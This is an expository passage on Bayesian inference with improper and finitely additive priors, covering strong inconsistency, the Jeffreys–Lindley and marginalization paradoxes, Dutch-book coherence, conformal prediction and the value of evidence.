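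The whole-number example of Fraser, Monette and Ng fails for a more serious reason. In that model X is roughly twice θ or half of it, and the flat prior leads to strong inconsistency. Suppose we cut the prior at a large number N. Half of all observations then exceed N/2. For these, the formal posterior gives probability 2/3 to candidates above N, which the truncated prior excludes. The ETV is therefore half of 2/3, or 1/3, however large N is. The EKL is half of log 3, or about 0.55. (Berger and colleagues report its limit as log 3, but the count gives half of that.)

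With a prior proportional to 1/θ, both errors tend to zero and the prior is permissible. The convergence is slow because the share of the prior on numbers between N/4 and N shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/log N. The ETV is about 2.1% when N is a million and 1.1% when N is a trillion.

### No proper prior comes close to a strongly inconsistent one

Berger and colleagues suggested from such examples that permissibility might exclude strong inconsistency. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié proved that it does, with a lower bound on the error of every proper approximation.

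The bound uses payoffs instead of statements. Let h be a payoff between −1 and 1 that depends on the data and the parameter. Let β be its lowest formal posterior expectation over all possible data, and let α be its highest sampling expectation over all parameter values. The extent of inconsistency, δ*, is the supremum of β − α over all such payoffs. A prior is strongly inconsistent in this general sense when δ* is positive. For a single statement, setting h to 1 when the statement is true and −1 when it is false doubles the gap between the probabilities. The 50-point gap in Flatland therefore gives an extent of at least 1.

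The theorem is that every proper prior πₙ satisfies

ETV(πₙ, π) ≥ δ*/2.

The proof applies the averaging identity to πₙ:

1. Draw θ from πₙ and then x from the model. For each θ the expected payoff is at most α, so the overall expected payoff is at most α.
2. Since πₙ is proper, its posterior expectations of h average to the same number, which is at most α.
3. The formal posterior expectation of h is at least β for every x, so its average over the same data is at least β.
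4. The two posteriors therefore disagree about the expected payoff by at least β − α on average. Two distributions can disagree about a payoff between −1 and 1 by at most twice their total variation distance, so the average distance is at least (β − α)/2. Choosing h well brings β − α as close to δ* as we like.

We can check the bound against the earlier count in Flatland. With hidden paths of up to five symbols, 1,296 of the 1,940 cases rule out a cancellation, to which the formal posterior still gives 75%, so the total variation distance is 75%. In the other cases the two posteriors are identical. The ETV is 1,296/1,940 × 75%, or 50.1%. For a limit of L symbols it is

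3^L / (2 · 3^L − 1),

which is 50.0004% at L = 10 and tends to exactly one half. The extent of inconsistency in Flatland must therefore be exactly 1, and no proper prior on paths, truncated or not, can bring the error below 50%.

For the exponential prior with a = 2, the bound is 68%. Stone's normal priors reach it in the limit, while truncation gives 84%. The size of the error depends on the approximation, but no approximation makes it small.

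The theorem rules out the usual defence of any strongly inconsistent prior, which is that the formal posterior approximates the posterior from some wide proper prior that the statistician actually holds. Over the data she expects, the formal posterior does not approximate the posterior from any such prior. She could still defend it on other grounds, but she would have to explain why it deserves belief in its own right.

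### Where the prior mass goes

A prior can pass the averaged test for one way of widening the range and fail it for another. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié show this with the prior 1 + exp(θ) and a normal observation of variance 1. The ETV tends to 52% when the range runs from −n to n, but both the ETV and the EKL tend to zero when it runs from −exp(2n) to n. This disproves Berger and colleagues' suspicion that if the EKL tends to zero for one way of widening the range, it does so for every way.

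At n = 10, the exponential part of the prior has a weight of about 22,000 in either range. In the range from −10 to 10, the flat part has a weight of only 20, so nearly all the probability is close to the upper edge. In the range from −485 million to 10, the flat part has a weight of 485 million, and the exponential part holds almost none of the probability. The prior is permissible because of these lopsided ranges. They don't help someone who thinks θ is between −10 and 10, because the formal posterior is a bad approximation to the posterior from her truncated prior. Permissibility requires only that some suitable sequence of priors exist, so a statistician who relies on it needs to check whether the priors in that sequence resemble her beliefs.

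This prior is also weakly inconsistent, and so is the prior on path lengths proportional to λ^√ℓ for λ above 1. Both are permissible. The averaged test ignores disagreements in regions where the approximating priors put little probability.

A prior can also fail the test without being even weakly inconsistent. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié construct a model in which θ is a whole number and the observation x is usually θ + 1 or θ − 1 with equal probability. The prior weight doubles each time θ increases by one. For x of 4 or more, the formal posterior gives probability 4/5 to the larger candidate for θ. Under any proper priors that approach this one, the larger candidate's average probability tends to 1/2, so the ETV is at least 30% in the limit. They then change the model at two points so that θ = 0 always produces x = 1 and no other θ does. For that pair, the posterior and sampling expectations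 of every payoff are equal. Both kinds of inconsistency require these expectations to differ at every pair of θ and x, so this one exception rules out both.

Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié found that an improper limit does not record where the mass of the priors ends up, and the averaged test also shows why this matters. Beta distributions, which are common priors for an unknown proportion θ, are an example. The beta(a, b) density is proportional to θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1), so as a and b tend to zero, the improper limit is always proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)). But a beta(0.001, 0.003) prior gives about 75% of its probability to proportions below 1%, while a beta(0.003, 0.001) prior gives them about 25%. The finitely additive limits preserve this difference.

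The same thing happens with whole numbers. The uniform distribution on the set of even numbers up to 2n² and odd numbers up to 2n + 1 has a flat improper limit as n grows. But at n = 100, 99% of the probability is on even numbers, and every finitely additive limit gives them probability one. Poisson distributions with growing means have no improper limit, but their finitely additive limits exist and do not change when we shift every number by one.

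Convergence for fixed data depends on the shape of the prior inside bounded regions. The averaged error also depends on where the proper priors put most of their mass, because that is where the statistician expects the data. An improper prior does not determine where that mass goes, so the prior 1 + exp(θ) can pass the averaged test with one set of ranges and fail it with another.

### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

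In hypothesis testing, proper priors alone can lead to a surprising limit as they are made wider. Suppose a physicist tests whether an effect θ is exactly zero. She gives that hypothesis probability one half and spreads the other half over a normal distribution with mean zero and variance n. She then makes one observation with variance 1 and gets x = 3. A conventional significance test would reject zero, with a p-value of 0.27%.

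The ratio of the probability density of x under θ = 0 to its density under the alternative is

√(1 + n) · exp(−n x² / (2(n + 1))).

This ratio is called the Bayes factor. Since the prior odds are even, it equals the posterior odds in favour of zero:

| Variance n of the alternative | Posterior probability that θ = 0, given x = 3 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 53% |
| 1,000,000 | 92% |
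| 100,000,000 | 99% |

A wider alternative spreads its predictions over a wider range and so gives less probability to data near 3. For large n, multiplying the variance by 100 makes the odds in favour of zero about ten times as high. Robert (2013) points out in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* that these odds grow without limit as the variance increases, whatever the value of x. The result doesn't depend on giving a single point positive probability. According to *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013), spreading that probability over a small interval around zero would have little effect.

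Finishing the process with a flat improper prior on the alternative creates a different problem. The constant in an improper prior normally cancels, but here it multiplies only one of the two hypotheses. The posterior probability of zero is 0.4% with a flat density of 1 and 82% with a flat density of 1/1,000. Under either density, all nonzero values are equally likely, and the problem gives no basis for choosing between the two densities.

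As n grows, the proper priors approach a point mass at zero, after rescaling, so for each fixed x the posterior approaches certainty that θ is zero. However, Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié show that the ETV is one half for every n, so the approximation never improves on average over the data that the physicist expects. In half of all cases θ comes from the wide distribution, and x is then almost always far from zero. When n is 100 million, the posterior probability that θ is zero exceeds one half only if x is within about 4.3 of zero, which happens in only 0.03% of the cases where θ is nonzero.

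Strong inconsistency is impossible here because the limit is itself a proper prior. The 99% in the table isn't an error for someone who really expects a nonzero effect to have a size in the thousands, but it is misleading for someone who chose a large variance only to avoid favouring any particular value. Robert doesn't consider the result paradoxical. He argues that someone who can say nothing about θ under the alternative has no reason to prefer the alternative to a definite value, and he takes this as grounds for prohibiting improper priors in tests of a single point.

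Dennis Lindley's original version, from 1957, keeps the prior fixed and increases the sample size. With 16,818 observations and an average 1.96 standard errors from zero, the significance test rejects θ = 0 at the 5% level, while the posterior probability that θ = 0 is 95%. Robert replies that nobody should expect the average to stay 1.96 standard errors from zero as the sample grows. If θ is not zero, the number of standard errors increases without limit, and both methods eventually reject θ = 0. But in the version with one observation and an ever wider prior, a wide enough prior can outweigh any amount of evidence against θ = 0.

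### The marginalization paradox

Improper priors can also make the answer depend on the order of the calculation. Stone and Philip Dawid published the first example in 1972 and a longer study with James Zidek in 1973. The 1972 example uses the uncalibrated instrument described earlier, whose two measurements x and y are independent and exponentially distributed. Again, θ is the ratio of the mean of Y to the mean of X, and 1/φ is the unknown scale.

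Alice sees both measurements and gives φ a flat prior. If her prior for θ is π(θ), her formal posterior is proportional to

π(θ) θ / (θ + z)³, where z = y/x.

It depends on the measurements only through their ratio, z. Bob sees only z. Its distribution does not involve φ, so he needs no prior for the scale. He starts with the same π(θ), and his posterior is proportional to

π(θ) θ / (θ + z)².

Alice could apparently throw away everything except z without changing her mind, which would leave her with the same information as Bob. Yet they disagree. Suppose θ is either 1 or 4, with equal prior probability:

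| Observed ratio z | Alice's probability that θ = 1 | Bob's probability that θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 69% |
| 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 8 | 37% | 31% |

If we draw θ from this prior and then z from the model, θ equals 1 in half of all cases. Bob's probability that θ equals 1 averages 50%, as the averaging identity requires, but Alice's averages about 63%.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes objected strongly. He held that each state of information determines a single correct prior, and the priors that express ignorance are usually improper, so the paradox threatened his whole approach. According to Wallstrom, Jaynes argued that the paradox came from reasoning directly about infinite quantities. In his view, an improper prior has meaning only as a limit of proper ones, and a careful calculation with limits would show that Alice and Bob had used different prior information.

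Wallstrom, in *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors*, locates the error in Alice's step from a posterior given x and z to one given z alone, where she must cancel a factor that is finite under a proper prior but infinite under hers. He thinks Jaynes was right about the source of the trouble but wrong to try to reconcile the two answers, since Alice's reasoning is invalid. According to *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017), her step requires both the pair (x, z) and z alone to have σ-finite distributions, meaning that we can divide the possible values into countably many sets of finite weight. The pair satisfies this condition, but z does not, because the flat prior on φ gives infinite weight to every interval of ratios. *Statistics with improper posteriors* (2018) interprets the example as showing a real difference between Kolmogorov's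 theory and Alfréd Rényi's, which takes conditional probability as basic and allows infinite total mass.

McCullagh and Han (2011), in *On Bayes' theorem for improper mixtures*, instead give Alice's posterior a probabilistic meaning. They treat an improper prior as describing an infinite random collection of parameter values, each with its own data. An observer can record only a region of the data space that contains finitely many cases. Alice's formula is correct for a case recorded by its x and y. Every interval of the ratio z contains infinitely many cases, so nobody can record cases by z alone. The theory therefore gives no posterior that could contradict hers. McCullagh and Han accept that this interpretation doesn't make a posterior coherent, and that it supports some strongly inconsistent ones.

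None of this tells someone with one pair of measurements whether to believe Alice. In *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?*, Stone, Dawid and Zidek reply that Bob's posterior needs no justification from Alice's set-up, because he starts from z alone and a known sampling distribution. They then carry out the test that Jaynes demanded. Give φ a proper prior with density λ exp(−λφ), which becomes flat as λ tends to zero. Alice's posterior is now proportional to

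π(θ) θ / (1 + w(θ + z))³, where w = x/λ.

For any fixed x and y, w grows without limit as λ shrinks, and the proper posterior approaches her original one. But a small λ also makes large values of φ probable, which produce small measurements. The two effects cancel exactly, so the distribution of w does not depend on λ. In the example, w exceeds 10 in 9% of cases if θ is 1 and in 2.4% if θ is 4. At z = 2, the proper posterior probability that θ = 1 is 66% when w is 10, 57% when w is 1 and 32% when w is 0.1. The average of this probability over w, with z fixed at 2, is Bob's 50%.

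Jaynes was therefore partly right, because under a proper prior for the scale Alice does learn something from x that Bob doesn't know. But this information sometimes raises her probability and sometimes lowers it. The improper prior makes x appear irrelevant and gives her the highest value in every case.

Stone, Dawid and Zidek show that other proper priors do lead to agreement. If φ has a gamma distribution with shape and rate both equal to λ, its density approaches 1/φ in shape as λ shrinks. With λ = 0.001, w is above 1,000 in more than 99% of cases, and Alice's posterior is almost always close to Bob's. The limiting prior, 1/φ, is right Haar measure for a change of scale. Stone and his coauthors now regret the word "paradox", which suggests that the two answers can be reconciled, and prefer "inconsistency".

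Wallstrom gives a general version of this solution. If a posterior for several parameters is a probability limit, the posterior for any one of them is too, so defining improper inference by probability limits prevents the paradox. This supports Jaynes's demand for limits, but not his use of limits with the observation held fixed. Requiring probability limits also leaves his programme with few priors. Stone showed that, in problems with a symmetry group, a formal posterior can be a probability limit only if the prior is right Haar measure and the group is amenable. This condition allows the priors for shifts and changes of scale, which account for most everyday uses of improper priors, but excludes the fully symmetric priors for several jointly normal quantities.

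## Betting against an agent with such posteriors

Someone who gives a statement probability p should be willing to buy or sell, at price p, a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A Dutch book is a set of such trades that makes her lose whatever happens, and it shows that her probabilities are incoherent. Whether a gambler can make a Dutch book against an agent with an improper or merely finitely additive prior depends on how many bets he may combine and on what counts as a loss.

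### Finitely many bets

De Finetti allowed the gambler only finitely many bets. By his standard, an agent's prices are coherent if no finite set of bets at those prices makes her lose in every possible outcome. A conditional probability P(E | H) is the price of a bet on E that is off, with all money returned, if H turns out to be false. Petturiti and Vantaggi (2016), in *Envelopes of conditional probabilities extending a strategy and a prior probability*, write the gambler's total gain from n such bets as

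G = Σ sⱼ (1(Eⱼ) − P(Eⱼ | Hⱼ)) 1(Hⱼ),

where 1(E) is 1 if E happens and 0 if it does not. The stake sⱼ is positive if the gambler buys the ticket and negative if he sells it. The agent is coherent if, for every finite choice of bets, G is zero or less in at least one of the outcomes where some bet stands.

Petturiti and Vantaggi note, citing Dubins, that any finitely additive prior combined with any statistical model meets this standard, and that the combination always extends to coherent conditional probabilities for every other event.

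The observer in Dubins's example is coherent by de Finetti's standard, which considers only finite sets of bets, even though her probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 1 whatever number X she learns. Suppose a gambler buys a ticket from her for 1/2 that pays 1 on heads, and arranges to sell it back for 1 if X = 1, if X = 2, and so on up to X = 20. If X is 20 or less, he gains 1/2. If X is above 20, he still holds the ticket, and he loses 1/2 if the coin landed tails. To be sure of a profit, he needs a separate conditional bet for every whole number. Only one of those bets would take effect, and he could get the same result by waiting to hear X and then selling, but de Finetti's standard still counts the plan as infinitely many bets.

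### Bets placed after the data

Heath and Sudderth (1976), in *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility*, count such a plan as a single betting system. Their paper, published in a journal in 1978, extends a game that Freedman and Purves analysed for finite spaces. A master of ceremonies picks θ, draws x from the model and announces x. A bookie, representing the statistician, posts odds on statements about θ, and a gambler places bets. The master of ceremonies then reveals θ, and the bookie and gambler settle the bets.

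A betting system consists of a statement A about the data and the parameter, and a bounded stake b(x) that can vary with the data. If q(A | x) is the bookie's probability for A after seeing x, the system pays the gambler

b(x) [1(A) − q(A | x)].

The bookie is Heath–Sudderth coherent if no finite set of betting systems gives the gambler a total expected payoff above some fixed positive amount for every θ. The expectation is over the data with θ fixed, as it is for coverage.

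Heath and Sudderth prove that a set of posteriors q is coherent exactly when some finitely additive prior π, with a corresponding distribution m for the data, satisfies

∫∫ φ(θ, x) p(dx | θ) π(dθ) = ∫∫ φ(θ, x) q(dθ | x) m(dx)

for every bounded payoff φ. This is the averaging identity again. It says that a single joint distribution is disintegrable over both the parameter and the data.

One direction of the proof is short. If the identity holds, the expected payoff of any combination of systems, averaged over π, equals the average over the data of its payoff at the bookie's own odds. That average is zero, so the expected payoff can't exceed a fixed positive amount everywhere. For the other direction, Heath and Sudderth use a separation theorem from functional analysis. If no combination of systems guarantees a positive expected payoff, the theorem gives a finitely additive π under which every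 system averages exactly zero, and the identity follows. The argument doesn't show that π is countably additive.

The standard checks the posteriors against the model but not against the bookie's prior. In Dubins's example, certainty of heads after every X is coherent in this sense, because someone certain of heads from the start would have the same posteriors. But someone who starts with a probability of 1/2 becomes equally certain, and that certainty does not average back to 1/2, so the prior of 1/2 has no posterior that satisfies the identity. The model in that example is only finitely additive, but *Coherent Inference from Improper Priors and from Finitely Additive Priors* (Heath and Sudderth, 1989) gives a case in which the model is countably additive and a finitely additive prior still has no posterior.

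### The Flatland bet

In Flatland, the last toss cancels a step with probability at most 1/4, whatever the hidden path. A statistician with a uniform prior on paths assigns probability at least 3/4 to a cancellation, whatever path she observes. She will therefore pay 3/4 for a ticket that pays 1 if the last toss cancelled a step.

She gains 1/4 if it did and loses 3/4 if it did not. For any hidden path except the empty one, her expected result is

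1/4 × 1/4 − 3/4 × 3/4 = −1/2.

If the hidden path is empty, no cancellation is possible and she loses 3/4. The gambler can make the same offer every time without knowing θ or looking at x. By Heath and Sudderth's theorem, no finitely additive prior on the paths leads to her posteriors, so she can't defend them by reinterpreting her improper prior as a finitely additive one.

The statistician could object that an expected loss is not a certain loss, and that she may well win in a single round. She could add that, having seen x, she considers the ticket fair and has no reason to care about an average over data she did not see. Eaton and Freedman acknowledge that de Finetti's results concern actual losses on unconditional bets, and that some people regard the move to expected losses on conditional bets as a small variation while others regard it as subversive.

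One reply is to repeat the bet. Over ten independent rounds, the statistician comes out ahead only if at least eight of the last tosses cancel a step, which has probability at most 0.04%. Martin relates this to Ronald Fisher's 1957 idea that an outside critic can bet on whether the statistician's own bets will pay off in the long run, without needing an opinion about θ. If the critic can profit from this, her method is unreliable. But repetition also lets the statistician learn, because she would notice that only about a quarter of her tickets paid out and could stop paying 3/4 for them.

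Eaton and Freedman's argument about pricing needs only one round. Suppose the statistician also sets a price before she sees x. The model gives the ticket at most a 1/4 chance of paying off under every hypothesis about the path, so she should be willing to sell it for 1/4. Once she sees x, she will buy it back for 3/4 and so lose 1/2 for certain.

She could avoid this loss by also setting her advance price at 3/4, but that protects her only if she learns x before θ. Otherwise, the gambler could sell her the ticket for 3/4, show her the hidden path before the last toss, and buy the ticket back for 1/4 or less. For any advance price c between 1/4 and 3/4, the gambler's profits from the two plans are at least 3/4 − c and c − 1/4. These bounds add up to 1/2, so at least one plan is profitable at any such price. If nobody will ever show her the path first, an advance price of 3/4 does save her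 from a certain loss, but it is three times the highest probability that her own model allows.

Lane and Sudderth (1985), in *Coherent Predictions are Strategic*, state the general condition for avoiding a certain loss. A forecaster posts odds P on a pair (x, y) in advance, and then odds q(x) on y after seeing x. She can avoid a certain loss exactly when P is finitely additive and satisfies

P(A) = ∫ q(x)(Aₓ) P₀(dx),

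where Aₓ is the set of y that make A true given x, and P₀ is the distribution of x under P. Her advance odds must therefore be the average of her later ones. Dubins's observer fails this test, although she passes de Finetti's.

### A standard method that fails

Flatland is an artificial problem, but Eaton and Freedman make the same kind of bet against the Jeffreys prior for p jointly normal quantities, which gives strongly inconsistent predictions of the next observation. If Σ is the matrix of their variances and covariances, the prior is

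dΣ / |Σ|^((p+1)/2),

where |Σ| is the determinant.

The gambler needs only the first quantity. Let T be its next value divided by the square root of the sum of its squared values in n past observations. For every Σ, √n · T has Student's t distribution with n degrees of freedom. Under the formal prediction, √(n − p + 1) · T has Student's t distribution with n − p + 1 degrees of freedom, so the two distributions of T agree only when p is 1.

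Suppose there are 20 observations. A ticket pays 1 if the next value of the first quantity is no further from zero than the root mean square of its 20 earlier values:

| Number of quantities, p | Statistician's price | Average value of the ticket | Her average loss per ticket sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.658 | 0.671 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.526 | 0.671 | 0.145 |
| 20 | 0.140 | 0.671 | 0.531 |

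The other quantities affect only the statistician's price, not how the first quantity varies, so the average value is the same in every row. With two quantities the error is hardly worth exploiting, but with 20 she sells the ticket for about a fifth of what it is worth. Eaton and Freedman show that estimates of the inverse of Σ have a similar fault.

They also prove that strong inconsistency and this kind of Dutch book always occur together. Suppose a payoff f has a posterior expectation of at most α for all data and a sampling expectation of at least β for all parameter values, with β greater than α. After seeing x, the gambler buys f from the statistician at its posterior expectation. The statistician considers each sale fair, but the gambler gains at least β − α on average for every parameter value. Conversely, a Dutch book gives a strong inconsistency because the gambler's net payoff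 has a posterior expectation of zero for all data and a sampling expectation above some fixed positive amount for all parameter values.

The equivalence applies to every strongly inconsistent prior, even one with a very small gap, such as exp(aθ) when a is close to zero. A Dutch book therefore proves only that an error exists, while the gambler's average profit gives an idea of its size.

Eaton and Freedman are cautious about the practical importance of such results, since few statisticians place bets when they analyse data. But Bayesians have often used Dutch books to argue against frequentist methods, and the same argument counts against some priors that Bayesians call objective.

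### Improper priors that pass

Heath and Sudderth show that many of the most common improper priors are coherent, by their definition, in models where an amenable group shifts the parameter and the data together. Their finitely additive prior is a limit of uniform distributions on larger and larger sets. It gives the posteriors that statisticians usually calculate from the matching improper prior.

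This covers the flat prior on a normal mean, in any number of dimensions, and the prior proportional to 1/σ when both the mean and the standard deviation σ are unknown. It also covers the Behrens–Fisher problem, which compares the means of two normal populations whose variances may differ.

A flat prior on a positive scale can fail. In Heath and Sudderth's example, x is uniform between θ/2 and 3θ/2. With a flat prior on θ, the formal posterior has density 1/(θ log 3) between 2x/3 and 2x, so the probability that θ is at most x is

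log(3/2) / log 3 ≈ 37%

for every x. But x is at least θ half the time, whatever the value of θ. The gambler can buy a ticket for 0.37 that is worth 0.50 on average. A prior proportional to 1/θ would give the correct price of 0.50.

The flat prior also leads to worse estimates here. If the penalty is the error as a fraction of the estimate, the best estimate under the formal posterior is 4x/3. Its average penalty is 28.4% for every θ, compared with 26.8% for the estimate 2x/√3 (about 1.155x). A decision rule is extended admissible if no other rule beats it by a fixed margin at every θ, so 4x/3 is not extended admissible, because 2x/√3 beats it in this way. Heath and Sudderth prove that when penalties are bounded and randomised rules are allowed, the extended admissible rules are exactly those that are optimal for some finitely additive prior.

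A coherent posterior can have poor coverage at some values of θ. The flat prior on 100 normal means is coherent, but in Stein's problem its 95% lower bound for the sum of squared means is almost always too high when the true sum is small. A gambler who bets against the bound makes a large profit in that case. His expected profit shrinks towards zero as the sum grows, so there is no fixed gain that he can expect at every parameter value.

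Coherence restricts the choice of prior more in bounded problems. Lane and Sudderth (1983), in *Coherent and Continuous Inference*, consider models that vary continuously with the parameter, where either the parameter space or the observation space is compact. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded.) They show that any coherent inference that varies continuously with the observation must come from a proper prior. For example, the number of heads in ten tosses has only eleven possible values, so coherent posteriors for the coin's bias always come from some proper prior.

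### Relevant subsets

In 1959 the statistician Robert Buehler proposed a similar test for confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval has correct coverage on average over all possible data, but a gambler may be able to pick out a set of data for which the coverage is not 95%. A set C of possible data is a relevant subset if the coverage among data in C is above the stated confidence by at least a fixed positive amount for every θ, or below it by at least a fixed positive amount for every θ.

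If two independent observations are each uniform between θ − ½ and θ + ½, the interval between them contains θ half the time, so it is an exact 50% confidence interval. But when the observations are more than ½ apart, they must lie on opposite sides of θ, and the interval is certain to contain it. This happens in a quarter of samples for every θ. A gambler who stakes ½ at even odds on coverage in only these samples always wins, even though the interval's overall coverage is exact. His average gain over all samples is 1/8.

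The flat prior avoids the problem because a statistician who set her odds from its posterior probabilities would take account of the distance between the observations. If they are a distance d apart, the formal posterior probability that θ lies between them is d/(1 − d) when d is below ½ and 1 when d is above ½.

A coherent prior can also fail Buehler's criterion. Buehler and Feddersen studied two normal observations with unknown mean μ and the prior 1/σ, and the 50% interval has coverage above 51.8% on a relevant subset of the pairs. The prior is still coherent in Heath and Sudderth's sense, because their standard is based on the gambler's average gain per sample, while Buehler's is based on his gain per bet placed. The gambler can bet on 63% of samples if μ is zero, about 2% if μ is three standard deviations from zero, and fewer than 0.01% if it is five standard deviations away.

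In this case the error is cautious, because the stated confidence is too low. Heath and Sudderth cite a proof by G. K. Robinson that no selection of data makes the stated confidence too high by at least a fixed amount, for either Student's intervals or the Behrens–Fisher intervals.

### Conformal prediction

A recent dispute about finitely additive beliefs concerns conformal prediction, a method that attaches error rates to the predictions of machine-learning models. Its simplest form uses the ranks of past observations. Suppose that no two observations are equal and that they are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The next observation is then equally likely to have any rank. After 19 observations, it will fall between the smallest and the largest with probability 18/20, or 90%.

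This is an average over the past data as well as the next observation. The statistician Bruce Hill proposed a stronger rule, which assigns the same probabilities given the actual past data, so that the next observation has probability 1/(n + 1) of falling in each of the n + 1 gaps around the n past values. Lane and Sudderth (1978), in *Diffuse Models for Sampling and Predictive Inference*, credit Hill with a proof that no countably additive distribution obeys this rule. They prove that some finitely additive distributions do, for every n.

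The case n = 1 shows why. Let s be +1 if X₁ is larger than X₂ and −1 if it is smaller, and let g be a bounded increasing function. Under Hill's rule s averages zero given X₁, so g(X₁)s also averages zero. By exchangeability, so does g(X₂)s. Subtracting one from the other shows that

|g(X₁) − g(X₂)|

averages zero. Under a countably additive distribution, X₁ and X₂ would then have to be equal with probability one, which contradicts the assumption that they differ. Under a merely finitely additive one, a quantity can average zero even though it is always positive. In the de Finetti lottery, 1 divided by the winning number is an example.

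Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025) claim in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* that any finitely additive exchangeable distribution that follows Hill's rule at every sample size must fail conglomerability and therefore "admits a Dutch book". The first claim is right. The distribution is merely finitely additive, so by the 1984 theorem of Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane it fails conglomerability in some partition.

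The second part does not follow under either standard described above. Heath and Sudderth's theorem concerns expected losses from finitely many betting systems, and it involves only the partitions formed by the data and the parameter. Datta and colleagues instead attribute to them a theorem that any failure of conglomerability allows a countable set of bets with a certain loss. Heath and Sudderth prove that a finitely additive version of the flat prior on a normal mean has coherent posteriors, but it would be open to a Dutch book if a failure in any partition were enough.

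For n = 2, Hill's rule can come from a coherent posterior. Lane and Sudderth note that Harold Jeffreys had assumed the rule for normal measurements with unknown mean and variance. With a prior proportional to 1/σ, the formal probability that the third measurement falls between the first two is exactly 1/3, as are the probabilities that it falls below both or above both. This prior is coherent, so a gambler who hears the first two measurements and then bets on the third can't secure a fixed expected gain.

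For larger samples, the relevant test under Lane and Sudderth's 1985 theorem is whether the forecaster's advance odds are the average of her odds after seeing the past data. Datta and colleagues do not apply this test. They only sketch their proof, and they cite an earlier work for the event and partition it needs. The partition is based on the tail of an infinite sequence, meaning facts about the sequence that no finite number of observations can affect. A forecaster never learns such a fact from a finite sample, so no gambler could settle bets conditional on it.

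Datta and colleagues do not dispute the coverage of conformal prediction, which produces a set of values. They object only to converting that set into Hill's probabilities and updating those probabilities as beliefs. They recommend keeping a countably additive model for beliefs and using conformal prediction as a final check on the model's output.

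## Foregone conclusions and paying not to learn

An agent with merely finitely additive beliefs can run into trouble even when no one is making a Dutch book against her, when she decides what evidence to look at. If she knows that an experiment will raise her probability for a hypothesis whatever the outcome, the result is a foregone conclusion. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1996), in *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion*, ask when this can happen and what such an agent should do about it.

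### The protection that countable additivity gives

Suppose an experimenter wants to convince a Bayesian of a hypothesis H. He can't fake data, but he chooses the experiments and may stop whenever he likes. Her prior probability for H is p, and he wants to raise her posterior probability to at least q. If her beliefs are countably additive, she assigns a probability of at most p/q to his ever succeeding.

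To see why, let h₁, h₂, … be all the sequences of results at which her probability for H first reaches q, and let R be the event that one of them occurs.

1. After each sequence the probability of H is at least q, so P(H and hᵢ) ≥ q P(hᵢ).
2. The sequences exclude one another. Adding over all of them gives P(H and R) ≥ q P(R).
3. P(H and R) can't exceed P(H), which is p. So P(R) ≤ p/q.

The chance of success when H is false is smaller. After each sequence, the probability that H is false is at most 1 − q, so P(R and not H) is at most (1 − q) P(R), which is at most (1 − q)p/q. Dividing by the prior probability that H is false gives

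P(R | not H) ≤ [p/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − q)],

the prior odds divided by the target odds. For a prior of 10%:

| Target q | Chance of ever reaching it | Chance if H is false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | at most 20% | at most 11% |
| 90% | at most 11% | at most 1.2% |
| 99% | at most 10.1% | at most 0.11% |

These limits can't be improved, because a test can reach them. If a test is always positive when H is true and positive one time in 81 when H is false, a positive result raises the probability of H from 10% to exactly 90%. A positive result occurs 11% of the time overall and 1.2% of the time when H is false.

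The bound uses the agent's own prior, so it is no guarantee for someone whose prior is badly wrong. If "not H" covers many parameter values, the last column is an average over them, and the chance at a particular value may be higher.

Finite additivity is enough for the proof when the list of sequences is finite. With an infinite list, the addition in step 2 needs countable additivity. Dubins's example, in which a coin toss determines whether a number comes from a geometric draw or the infinite lottery, shows how the bound can fail without it. In that example p is one half and q is one, so the bound would be 50% overall and zero when the coin lands tails, but both chances are actually 100%. Step 2 fails because, as before, the probabilities of the separate numbers add up to only one half.

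### A free observation worth less than nothing

In a decision problem from Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, deciding now is worth 0 to the agent and waiting for free evidence is worth −0.5. A bet on Dubins's coin that pays her 1 on heads and costs her 2 on tails gives these values. Before she learns X, her probability of heads is one half, so the bet is worth

½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −0.5.

She turns the bet down and gets 0. She knows in advance that if she waits until she has learned X, she will be certain of heads whatever the number is, and will take the bet. Waiting therefore gives her the same payoff in every case as taking the bet now, which she values at −0.5, so she should be willing to pay up to 0.5 to avoid hearing the number.

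This contradicts a well-known theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. According to the theorem, an agent who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she acts. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

The proof is short. Let a* be the best act given what the agent believes now, and write U(a) for the payoff of act a. After seeing x, she can choose whichever act is best given x, and a* is still available, so

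maxₐ E[U(a) | x] ≥ E[U(a*) | x].

Averaging both sides over x turns the left-hand side into the value of waiting. The right-hand side becomes E[U(a*)], the value of deciding now, provided that conditional expectations average back to unconditional ones. This condition, called disintegrability, fails in Dubins's example. The bet there is worth 1 given each value of X, so its conditional values average 1, but its value beforehand is −0.5.

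A finite lottery satisfies the condition. With 1,000 tickets, the agent takes the bet only if the probability of heads is above two thirds, which happens when X is 8 or less. This occurs 99.6% of the time after heads and 0.8% of the time after tails, so waiting is worth about 0.49. With a million tickets, waiting is worth 0.49998. She would therefore pay almost 0.5 to see the number in a large finite lottery, whereas in the infinite lottery she would pay almost 0.5 to avoid seeing it.

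The loss also depends on her being unable to commit in advance. If she could promise now to refuse the bet whatever she learns, hearing X would do her no harm. But she would have to keep the promise even when she was certain that breaking it would gain her 1.

Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's theorem also assumes the agent is certain she will update by conditionalisation, which means adopting her present conditional probabilities as her new ones. An agent who doubts this may be rationally required to reject free evidence. Dubins's observer has no such doubt, and her problem arises because she updates as planned.

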